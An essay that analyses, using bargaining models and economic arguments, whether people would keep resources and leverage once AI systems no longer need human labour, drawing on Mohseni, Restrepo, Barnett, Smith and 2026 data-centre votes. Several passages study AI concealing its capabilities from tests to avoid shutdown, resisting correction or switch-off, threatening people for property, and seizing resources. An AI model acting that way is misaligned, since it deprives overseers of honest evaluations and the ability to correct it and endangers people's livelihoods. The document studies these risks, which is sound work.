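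The two sides reach the kind of bargain that Nash described, except that the AI may have more bargaining power, for example because it is more patient or can act faster.

### What people can get by trading

Suppose the AI does not care about people at all and has a capability of 100. If its independence is 0.7, it would achieve 70 with all the resources and no human help. If it leaves people the fifth of the resources they need to stay as well off as before, and they cooperate, it achieves 80, so it gains 10 from the deal. If its independence is 0.85, it would achieve 85 alone and still only 80 with people, so it would refuse. Without care or imposed costs, exchange can therefore keep people at their earlier welfare only while the AI's independence is below 0.8.

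This assumes that keeping human workers and their institutions going takes no more than a fifth of the resources. If it took 30 per cent, the limit would be 0.7.

The limit is the same for a more capable AI. With a capability of 1,000, the AI in the first case would compare 700 with 800 and make the same choice. Its choice depends on how much it needs people. Mohseni assumed that independence would rise as AI becomes more capable, but did not derive it from the model. The assumption seems likely to hold if robots learn to build and repair computers, but if new tasks for people kept appearing, independence might never reach the limit.

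People's ability to damage the AI's output can make up for some loss of the AI's dependence on them. Suppose an AI has a capability of 100 and people could reduce its output by 10 by destroying equipment. With an independence of 0.85, the AI would get 75 if bargaining failed, so it would prefer to leave people their fifth and keep 80. The bargain would no longer benefit both sides, since the AI would get 85 if people did not exist. The threat also weakens as the AI grows, because a loss of 10 is a tenth of what it can achieve at a capability of 100 but only a hundredth at 1,000.

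Even an AI that depends on people might leave them poorer than before. If keeping people at work took only 5 per cent of the resources, that share would give them a welfare of 0.221. They would refuse this because their fallback is 0.316, so an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would have to offer slightly more than the fallback. That would take about 7.6 per cent of the resources, well short of the 20 per cent they need. Serfs were in much the same position, because their lord needed them but could leave them with little more than they would have had by refusing.

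Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values to see how much bargaining power matters. At 62 per cent of them, some deal could have left both sides better off even if the AI did not care about people. Because of the AI's bargaining power, the deal they actually reached left both better off at only 37 per cent of the combinations. These percentages depend on which values Mohseni chose to try, so they are not probabilities.

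### How much an independent AI would have to care

If the AI no longer needs people and they cannot harm it, letting them keep resources only reduces what it can use for its own goals. It will not leave them a fifth of the resources unless it cares enough about their welfare.

At a capability of 10, leaving people a fifth costs the AI 2 and gives people 0.632. An AI with a care of 0.5 would weigh the two equally and refuse. It would need a care of at least 0.76, because 0.76 × 0.632 is about the same as 0.24 × 2. The minimum rises with capability:

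| Capability | Minimum care needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

Mohseni warned that a particular value of care means little by itself, because it depends on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goals. The upward trend is more informative, but it depends on the AI's goals being insatiable. An AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible can always use another power station. An AI whose goal is to run the trains on time might have little use for more resources after a certain point, and the care it needed would then stop rising. When Mohseni repeated the calculations with goals whose value did not grow with capability, no combination of values required a care of 0.9 or more, compared with 42 per cent of combinations in the original calculations.

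Economic growth could also reduce the share of resources that people need. If people could produce fifty times as much from the same resources, they would need only 2 per cent of them, and trade could work until the AI's independence reached 0.98. Trade could not work at an independence of 1, because a completely independent AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to leave them even 2 per cent. Food and housing also take some land and energy, however good the technology becomes.

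Care for people might not last in a world with many AI systems. Suppose that caring systems give people a fifth of the resources they control, uncaring ones give nothing, and each system grows in proportion to what it keeps. The uncaring systems will spread unless they expect to lose at least a fifth of their resources in penalties. If inspectors catch half of them and confiscate 30 per cent of what they have, the average loss is 15 per cent, which is too little. Confiscating half would raise the average loss to 25 per cent and stop them from spreading.

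If the inspectors are AI systems, and only caring ones report offenders, the same penalty works only while uncaring systems are rare. Once uncaring systems make up more than a fifth of the population, too few caring inspectors are left to stop them. Mohseni therefore recommended drawing inspectors from outside the AI systems they inspect.

### What a human-run sector would change

A human-run sector with its own farms, clinics and workshops would mainly improve people's fallback. Suppose that if bargaining failed, people would lose half of their earlier welfare without such a sector, but only a fifth with it. The sector would then raise their fallback from 0.316 to 0.506. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would have to leave them about 14 per cent of the resources to get their cooperation, up from 7.6 per cent. All the people in the bargain would benefit, including those who never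 worked in the sector.

But the AI would give up 14 per cent of the resources only if it depended on people for at least that much. With an independence of 0.9, it would give up at most 10 per cent, so there would be no deal and people would live on their fallback of 0.506. They would be better off than without the sector but would have no influence over the AI-run economy.

The human-run sector has leverage only if it can withhold something that the AI-run economy needs. Suppose the sector's workers maintain the power lines, and the AI would lose 30 per cent of its productivity without their work. The AI would then accept leaving people up to 30 per cent of the resources. If robots took over most of the repairs and the loss fell to 5 per cent, it would leave people 5 per cent at most. The sector's farms and clinics might run as well as before, but the AI-run economy would lose nothing if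 it were denied access to them.

Mohseni assumes that if bargaining fails, the AI gets what it could achieve with all the resources, but people would presumably keep some of them to live on. Suppose people had a secure hold on a tenth of the land and energy. Without a deal, a fully independent AI could then get only the other nine-tenths, so it would lose nothing by agreeing to leave people their tenth. At five times the old productivity, that tenth would give people a welfare of 0.393. The AI would still have no reason to give them more, so secure ownership could protect a human-run sector's resources but would not help people get a larger share.

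### Competing suppliers and coalitions

The discussion so far has treated all of humanity as one bargaining party, which is unrealistic. Suppose two towns can each maintain the power lines, and each has a fallback worth 0.316. If the first town asks for a deal worth 0.5, the second can offer to do the work for 0.45, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above 0.316. The AI-run economy might collapse without maintenance, but either town can provide it. Mohseni proved that identical suppliers who compete in this way get only their fallback, however much the AI depends on what they sell.

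A human-run sector would help here by raising the point at which the undercutting stops. If both towns had a fallback of 0.506, neither would work for less. To get more, they would have to form a coalition and refuse to undercut each other. The model does not cover what would hold the coalition together. Either town could take all the work by secretly lowering its price, and a third town might learn to do the same repairs.

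Competition among AI systems would have the opposite effect. If several systems wanted the same people's work, they would bid up the human share until the winner gained nothing from that work. Peasants in Java and Siam benefited similarly when rival lords wanted followers. But even rival AI systems would not pay for work they could do without, and systems that are copies of one model or belong to one company might not compete at all.

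A coalition could also leave most people out. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI needs, such as computer chips. This group stays at least as well off as before until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about no one. For the other 95 per cent to stay as well off, the AI's level of care must be 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5. But Mohseni assumes that the 95 per cent are weaker bargainers and would lose 80 per cent of their earlier welfare if bargaining failed, compared with 20 per cent for the small group. Without these assumptions, they would need no care from the AI at an independence of 0.5. A good fallback for everyone might therefore narrow the gap considerably. Without one, most people would depend on how the chip owners chose to treat them.

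### Terms fixed early and terms fixed late

The terms people can get also depend on when they agree to them. Suppose people can still stop AI development and keep a welfare of 0.7. If development continues, the economy will grow enough that people could have 0.8 and the AI could also gain. But by then the AI will be independent and will offer people only 0.316. If people expect this, they will stop development now, and both sides will miss out on the growth.

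Both would do better if the AI could commit in advance to leaving people with 0.8. A promise made today may not hold in twenty years if nobody can enforce it, and Mohseni acknowledged that the party it binds might by then be able to outwit the enforcers. But waiting is worse, because people have to bargain for the commitment and will have less to bargain with later.

A moderately caring AI would not necessarily solve this problem. In one of Mohseni's examples, people wastefully stopped development in 65 per cent of the possible later situations when the AI did not care about them, and in 86 per cent when its level of care was 0.8. The share rose because the caring AI offered people such a good deal at first that they had more to lose by continuing. At 0.99 the share was still 43 per cent, and the wasteful stops disappeared only when the level of care passed about 0.995.

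People also have to know when to stop. If they would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, then every highly capable AI, even one that cares about them, has a reason to hide what it can do. In the model, all of them hide it if they lose little by hiding and highly capable systems are not too common. People then learn nothing from capability tests, and may not find out that the AI no longer needs them until it is too late to bargain.

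### Whether law could protect people

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people would not need to share AI's values if they shared its laws. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retired person has few skills to offer and mainly needs the country to respect property. If the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people, Hanson argued, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income".

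Sharing a legal system with people would give the robots some reason to leave people's property alone, since a robot that helped seize it might weaken the protection of its own. But one legal system can treat groups very differently. Caribbean planters, for example, used courts and taxes against former slaves. People who lived on investments or state payments would also depend on whoever made and enforced the rules. Kulveit and colleagues warned that if governments handed out the wealth AI produced, citizens would become dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

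In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI systems some legal rights. They began with a game in which people and AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

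Salib and Goldstein argued that AI systems which could make contracts, own property and sue for damages would have a better option than attacking. In their example, each side earns only 3 per trade, but they can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. This makes peace possible but not certain, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking too.

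The result depends on how much both sides value the distant future. Salib and Goldstein left this out of their calculation and said that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed for peace. But if a party is impatient enough, no number of trades will secure peace. If it values each trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even endless trading is worth only 3,000 to it.

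Peace might also be on very poor terms for people. Salib and Goldstein gave the example of a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side had an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 per cent of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more than that. If the AI instead had a 90 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 per cent, the AI could expect 85.5 per cent from fighting and people 9.5 per cent. Both would then prefer peace even if it left people with 10 per cent, which would mean losing most of what they had.

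Salib and Goldstein accepted that rights would not protect people who had nothing the AI wanted, or people whom an AI could defeat while losing almost nothing. They thought people might stay useful for a long time, because even an AI that was better at everything might prefer to spend its limited computing power on other things. They also suggested delaying people's loss of leverage by forbidding AI systems to improve at work that people still did better, which would keep the AI more dependent on people. People could also build an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked them, so that the AI would lose more by attacking.

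Both measures have to be in place while people can still enforce them. Salib and Goldstein thought it safer to grant AI systems rights too early than too late, though they recognised that such rights might be hard to take back. Mohseni objects that someone still has to enforce the law after people lose their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much it cares about them.

### Whether AI would have a reason to harm people

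An AI that does not need people might leave them alone. Barnett (2024) argued this in the comments on his post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which supported Salib and Goldstein's proposal. He argued that as people became less important to the economy, AI could harm them more easily but would have less reason to. He compared people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, whom most people never think of attacking because they do not get in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

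One commenter thought AI systems might instead threaten people to get their property. Each time the systems grew stronger, they could demand more in return for not attacking. Barnett agreed that this could happen but did not think it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He expected people could still have a comfortable retirement. In Mohseni's model, however, new wealth helps people only if the AI has some reason to share it.

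Mohseni agreed with Barnett about the case where an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have. People would then lose nothing if bargaining failed, and their fallback would be the full 0.632. A human-run sector in this position could do well without leverage. But some people want to live comfortably and also be able to correct or switch off the AI. An AI with goals of its own, even modest ones, has a reason to resist this, so it would accept such control only if it cared about people to some extent. In the model, it needs to care more when the controls work better, because effective controls interfere more with its goals.

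Barnett's argument is weakest where AI wants the same resources as people. He considered the objection that AI might kill people as people kill wild animals when clearing forests, without any malice, but he thought this unlikely. The settlement of the Southeast Asian hills after 1945 suggests that the danger is real even between groups of people, because governments there wanted the land and had little need for its inhabitants.

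## Could a human-run sector supply itself beside AI?

### A zone without AI

If people could always go back to living as they did before AI, AI should not be able to make them poorer. Restrepo (2025) turned this idea into a formal result in *We Won't be Missed*. He models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of human work with computers. In this economy, computing power keeps growing, and firms compete for both computing power and workers.

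Suppose 1,000 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce produced goods worth $30 million a year before AGI. After AGI arrives, they could set up what Restrepo calls a "no-AGI zone" and produce the same $30 million by the old methods. If firms outside offered them only $25 million, they would do better in the zone. Restrepo concluded that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, even if nobody sets up a zone. Lewis's family farms set a minimum for factory wages in the same way.

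The result covers total wages, so a translator could still lose most of her income while a carpenter gained. It also compares AGI with an economy in which computers do no work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) replied to Restrepo in *Discussion* that workers are much less certain to gain from here on, because automation has already begun. They cited research showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

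Other writers have imagined people living in such a sector. *Can homo sapiens sustain an economy parallel to AI's?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether people whom an advanced economy no longer needed could ignore it and keep trading with each other, assuming the rest of the world respected their property. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a "dual" economy in which people and independent AI systems each build up their own machines and buildings. The human part would become a tiny share of the whole, although inequality within it might be fairly low. They expect this arrangement to last only while the AI systems respect human property, and warn that two economies on one planet might conflict over energy, land and minerals.

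### What the zone would need

Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He accepts that the argument breaks down if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. A wheat farmer in the zone needs land and a baker needs fuel, so if AI firms bid up the price of both, the zone can no longer make bread as cheaply.

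Restrepo thought this problem would be limited, partly because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argued, people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, because people own the land. That may be true of people as a group, but it would not help a farmer who rents. Thompson and colleagues were less confident about supply. They wrote that Restrepo's results would hold only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as labour.

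The proof also assumes that a small group can produce as much per person as the whole economy did. A thousand people might include three doctors, but probably nobody who can make antibiotics or smelt steel. A zone of 50 million people would come much closer to matching the whole economy's output per person. Its members would still need tools and the knowledge to use them. The poorer families of Lango, for example, had more land than they could dig with their hoes.

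### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Outside the zone, workers in Restrepo's model cannot earn more than it would cost to replace them for long. If the computing power needed to do an accountant's job costs 10 dollars an hour, no firm will pay her more than 10. Her wage stays above zero because computing power is scarce and has other uses, but it stops rising with the economy. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing power and computers supply another 100, workers get half of all income. Once computers supply 9,900 units, workers get 1 per cent, even if their pay has not changed.

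Restrepo also divided work into two kinds. Growth requires more and more "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy or doing science, but not more "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, AI eventually does at least part of every bottleneck job, while some supplementary jobs may stay entirely human. The jobs most likely to stay entirely human are therefore the ones the economy could most easily do without, so a strike by the people doing them would have little force. He observed that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed", so people in his model have almost no leverage even though they have a good fallback.

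### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reached a gloomier conclusion about wages by adding land to a standard formula for economic output:

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as machines and buildings, and $W$ is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output:

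$$w = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}W^{c}$$

Barnett counted AGI as extra labour because it could do any job. The table shows what happens if the amount of land stays the same and $a$, $b$ and $c$ take the invented values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Change | Wage | Rent per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour | Falls by 84% | 16 times as high |
| 100 times the labour and capital | Falls by 37% | 63 times as high |
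| The same, with technology twice as good | Rises by 26% | 126 times as high |

Better technology can therefore keep wages up, and Barnett thought it might do so for many years after AGI arrived. But he expected innovation to slow as it approached physical limits. Even 1 per cent annual productivity growth, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply output per worker by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the number of AI systems kept growing after innovation had slowed, the shortage of land would push wages down.

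In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. An AI worker needs only hardware and electricity, so the wage could settle too low to feed a person. Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These odds are his own guesses, not results of the formula.

Barnett was writing about wages, and was fairly optimistic about living standards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that most families would live well from investments, property and state benefits. They pointed to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions. This comparison depends on citizens controlling the state. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that people with almost no capital might starve, though they thought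 the risk small in rich democracies. Those people would most need a human-run sector, but they are also the least likely to own land for one.

### Comparative advantage and its exception

The economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026) that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment and a human doctor produces $200, but the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. The AI is therefore better used for engineering, while the human sees the patient. Economists call this comparative advantage, meaning that people do the work at which their disadvantage is smallest.

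The argument depends on AI being limited by something human workers don't need, such as computing power. But people and AI both need energy and land. Smith accepted that if AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or even food. Similarly, horses were still good at pulling things after the car arrived, but people had more profitable uses for the city land under their stables.

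Smith doubted that energy would become the main limit. He wrote that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be limiting the supply of computing power. But in the 2026 version of his post, he stressed that it could be read as a case for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need.

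Barnett replied to such arguments that people can use comparative advantage to choose their work, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) made the same objection in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. Trade theorists take a country's workers as given and do not usually ask whether their work is worth the cost of feeding them. Korinek and Juelfs also calculated that if the cost of machines that replace workers halves every two years, a machine that costs a billion dollars today will cost 1,000 dollars in about 40 years.

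Smith and Barnett both think people would be in trouble if AI took most of the land and energy. They disagree mainly about how likely that is.

### A tenant, an owner and a land tax

Suppose a family grows crops worth $5,000 a year on a small plot, and an AI firm offers $20,000 a year to rent the land for a data centre. If the family rents the plot, it will lose it, because even selling the whole crop would not cover the higher rent. If the family owns the plot, it can refuse the offer and keep growing its food.

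A land tax could force the owner out too. A buyer who wants a 5 per cent return would pay 400,000 dollars for land that earns 20,000 a year. A yearly tax of 2 per cent on that value would be 8,000, so the family could sell its whole crop and still owe 3,000. Like the cash taxes in colonial Kenya, this tax would force the family to earn money even though it had enough to eat. Buyers would probably pay less for taxed land, but its value would settle at about 286,000 and the tax at about 5,700, still more than the crop is worth.

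At the original valuation, the family could instead lease two-fifths of the plot to the firm for 8,000 dollars, pay the tax and grow 3,000 dollars' worth of food on the rest. Or it could lease the whole plot, keep 12,000 dollars after tax and buy more than twice as much food as it used to grow. The second choice would make the family richer, but the human-run sector would lose a farm.

Korinek and Juelfs recommended taxing land more as wages shrink, because a tax cannot reduce the amount of land. This is a good way to pay for benefits, but without an exemption it could push out people who live from their own plots. The government could instead tax a small farm on its value as farmland. At the same 5 per cent return, land that yields 5,000 a year is worth 100,000, and a 2 per cent tax on it would be 2,000.

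The example assumes that food prices stay the same. If data centres took so much farmland that food became four times as expensive, the crop would be worth 20,000 and even the tenant could compete. But the price would rise that far only if enough people could afford to pay it. Smith mentioned a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions. Cash crops grown for distant buyers are thought to have made it worse.

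### Electricity prices so far

Competition for energy has so far cost American households fairly little. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They estimated that data centres opened between 2020 and 2025 raised electricity prices in the areas studied by 1.70 dollars per megawatt-hour for households and 5.40 for industry. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay an extra 17 dollars.

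Other estimates differ. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports an increase that would cost the same household about 38 dollars a year at July 2026 prices. Tuvel (2026) answered the title question of *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?* with "mostly not yet".

An Electric Power Research Institute study based on data from 2015 to 2024 found that data centres lowered household electricity bills, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *New Study Shows Data Centers LOWER Residential Electricity Bills* (2026). The website covers the gas industry, which has an interest in selling fuel for data centres, but the finding is plausible. Suppose a grid costs 100 million dollars a year to maintain and customers use a million megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour has to bring in 100 dollars for maintenance. If a data centre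 buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours and the grid needs no expansion, that amount drops to 80 dollars. If the grid has to expand, bills can rise instead.

Averages also hide differences between households. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* describes a study that found that these costs fall disproportionately on poorer rural households, the group most likely to include people living partly from their own land. Even so, an extra 17 or 38 dollars a year is far from the situation Smith feared, in which people could not afford food. Electricity prices also can't show whether data centres are outbidding farmers for land.

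### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They favoured limiting data centres in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month pauses | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, local votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
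| Rejected rezoning and other measures that would have helped data centres | 6 |
| Opposed data centres in non-binding votes | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement for data centres and other projects | 1 |

The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. The places that voted were not a random sample, since people are more likely to organise a ballot where they expect a data centre. But opposition in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, extended well beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites a poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

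Few of these voters can have been defending a human-run sector. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported anger about utility costs and pollution, and Trapnell adds worries about water, noise and the land data centres take up. Most of the voters presumably still bought their food in shops and their electricity from the grid. They had some leverage because developers need permission to build, whether or not the voters can feed themselves or anyone needs their labour.

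A town's leverage depends on the developer's next-best site. If building in the town would save the firm 10 million dollars compared with building at that site, the town could ask for almost that much in return for permission, but it could ask for almost nothing if a neighbouring town had an equally good site and welcomed data centres. When many towns ban data centres, developers have fewer alternatives, so any town still willing to negotiate has more leverage.

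Some of the measures let a town demand better terms, which a complete ban rules out. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any large development, with thresholds of 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power and half a million gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, requires financial guarantees from large data centres that want certain tax breaks.

Votes can also protect people who own no land. If the town in the earlier example banned data centres, the firm's offer of 20,000 would disappear and the tenant could stay. The plot's value would fall to about 100,000 and the tax to 2,000, so an owner who wanted to farm could afford the tax, but one who wanted to sell would lose 300,000. Voters can stop all the landowners in a town from selling to the firm, whereas a family that owns land can only refuse to sell its own plot.

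Both kinds of power depend on the government. A state legislature could override local bans, and officials might care less about voters if governments came to need their people less, as Kulveit and colleagues feared.

### Leaving for cheaper goods

A human-run sector could lose its customers even if it kept its land. The LessWrong question is whether members would have to agree to trade only with each other, or whether they would do so anyway. This probably depends on how much money they have from outside. Suppose a shoemaker in the sector charges 100 dollars for a pair of shoes and an AI-run factory charges 20. Members who have nothing to sell to the outside economy cannot get the 20 dollars, so they pay the shoemaker in vegetables. Members with a pension, some shares or a plot to lease will be tempted to buy the factory's shoes.

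A universal basic income would give every member money to spend outside the sector. They would be better off, but if they bought factory shoes, the sector's shoemaker might have to close. If the payments later stopped, members would have no money for factory shoes and no one to make shoes for them. As with the Lauje families who planted cacao, each member could have a good reason for a choice that weakened everyone's fallback.

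The change could also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which a coordinator directs specialists, and a person or an AI can fill either role. In one example, AI gradually gets better at coordinating. Firms staffed only by people survive until AI-only production becomes cheaper than human production at the wage workers could earn elsewhere. Those firms then disappear, and the number of human specialists drops from twelve to zero. In another example, AI gets better at the specialists' own tasks, and a firm replaces them gradually. If the change is sudden, a sector that waits for its sales to decline before protecting its workshops might act too late.

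Members could agree to ban or tax outside goods. In the example, a ban would cost a member 80 dollars per pair of shoes, and the cost would grow as AI-made goods got cheaper. People who cared about the community might accept this for years, but a ban would be hardest on the poorest members.

### Skills, medicine and defence

Skills can disappear even if people expect to need them again. Smith imagined that AI took over medicine for ten years, and that human doctors then became the better choice again because computing power had more valuable uses. By then, he wrote, the medical schools would have withered. A human-run sector would face the same problem if its members went to AI-run hospitals. If nine out of ten patients did so, a surgeon who used to do 200 operations a year would do only 20, and would have trouble staying competent or training a successor. To keep human medicine as a fallback,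 some patients would have to choose human doctors before they needed to, perhaps at some risk to their health.

A reply to the LessWrong question suggests the Old Order Amish as the closest precedent. They avoid much modern technology, keep strong traditions and, according to the reply, trade mostly among themselves. The reply gives no figures on how much they buy from outside or how many members leave. The Amish show that a community can turn down convenient technology for generations, but they are weaker evidence of self-sufficiency. They sell food and furniture to other Americans, use outside hospitals and rely on American courts to protect their farms. Their neighbours also still earn wages. An Amish carpenter competing with AI-made furniture, on land that an AI firm wanted to rent, would be in a much harder position.

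A sector that could not make its own medicine and machines would need something to sell. Suppose a community of 10,000 people feeds itself but needs $2 million worth of medicine and spare parts a year. Leasing 100 plots to AI firms at $20,000 each per year would pay for them. The community could then live quite well, as long as the firms kept wanting the land and paying rent for it.

Defence is harder to buy. Growiec and colleagues warned that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and take over all the machines and buildings. The Amish can live without an army because the United States protects them. A human-run sector that refused to use AI weapons would probably lose to anyone who had them, so it would need the AI-run economy to protect it.
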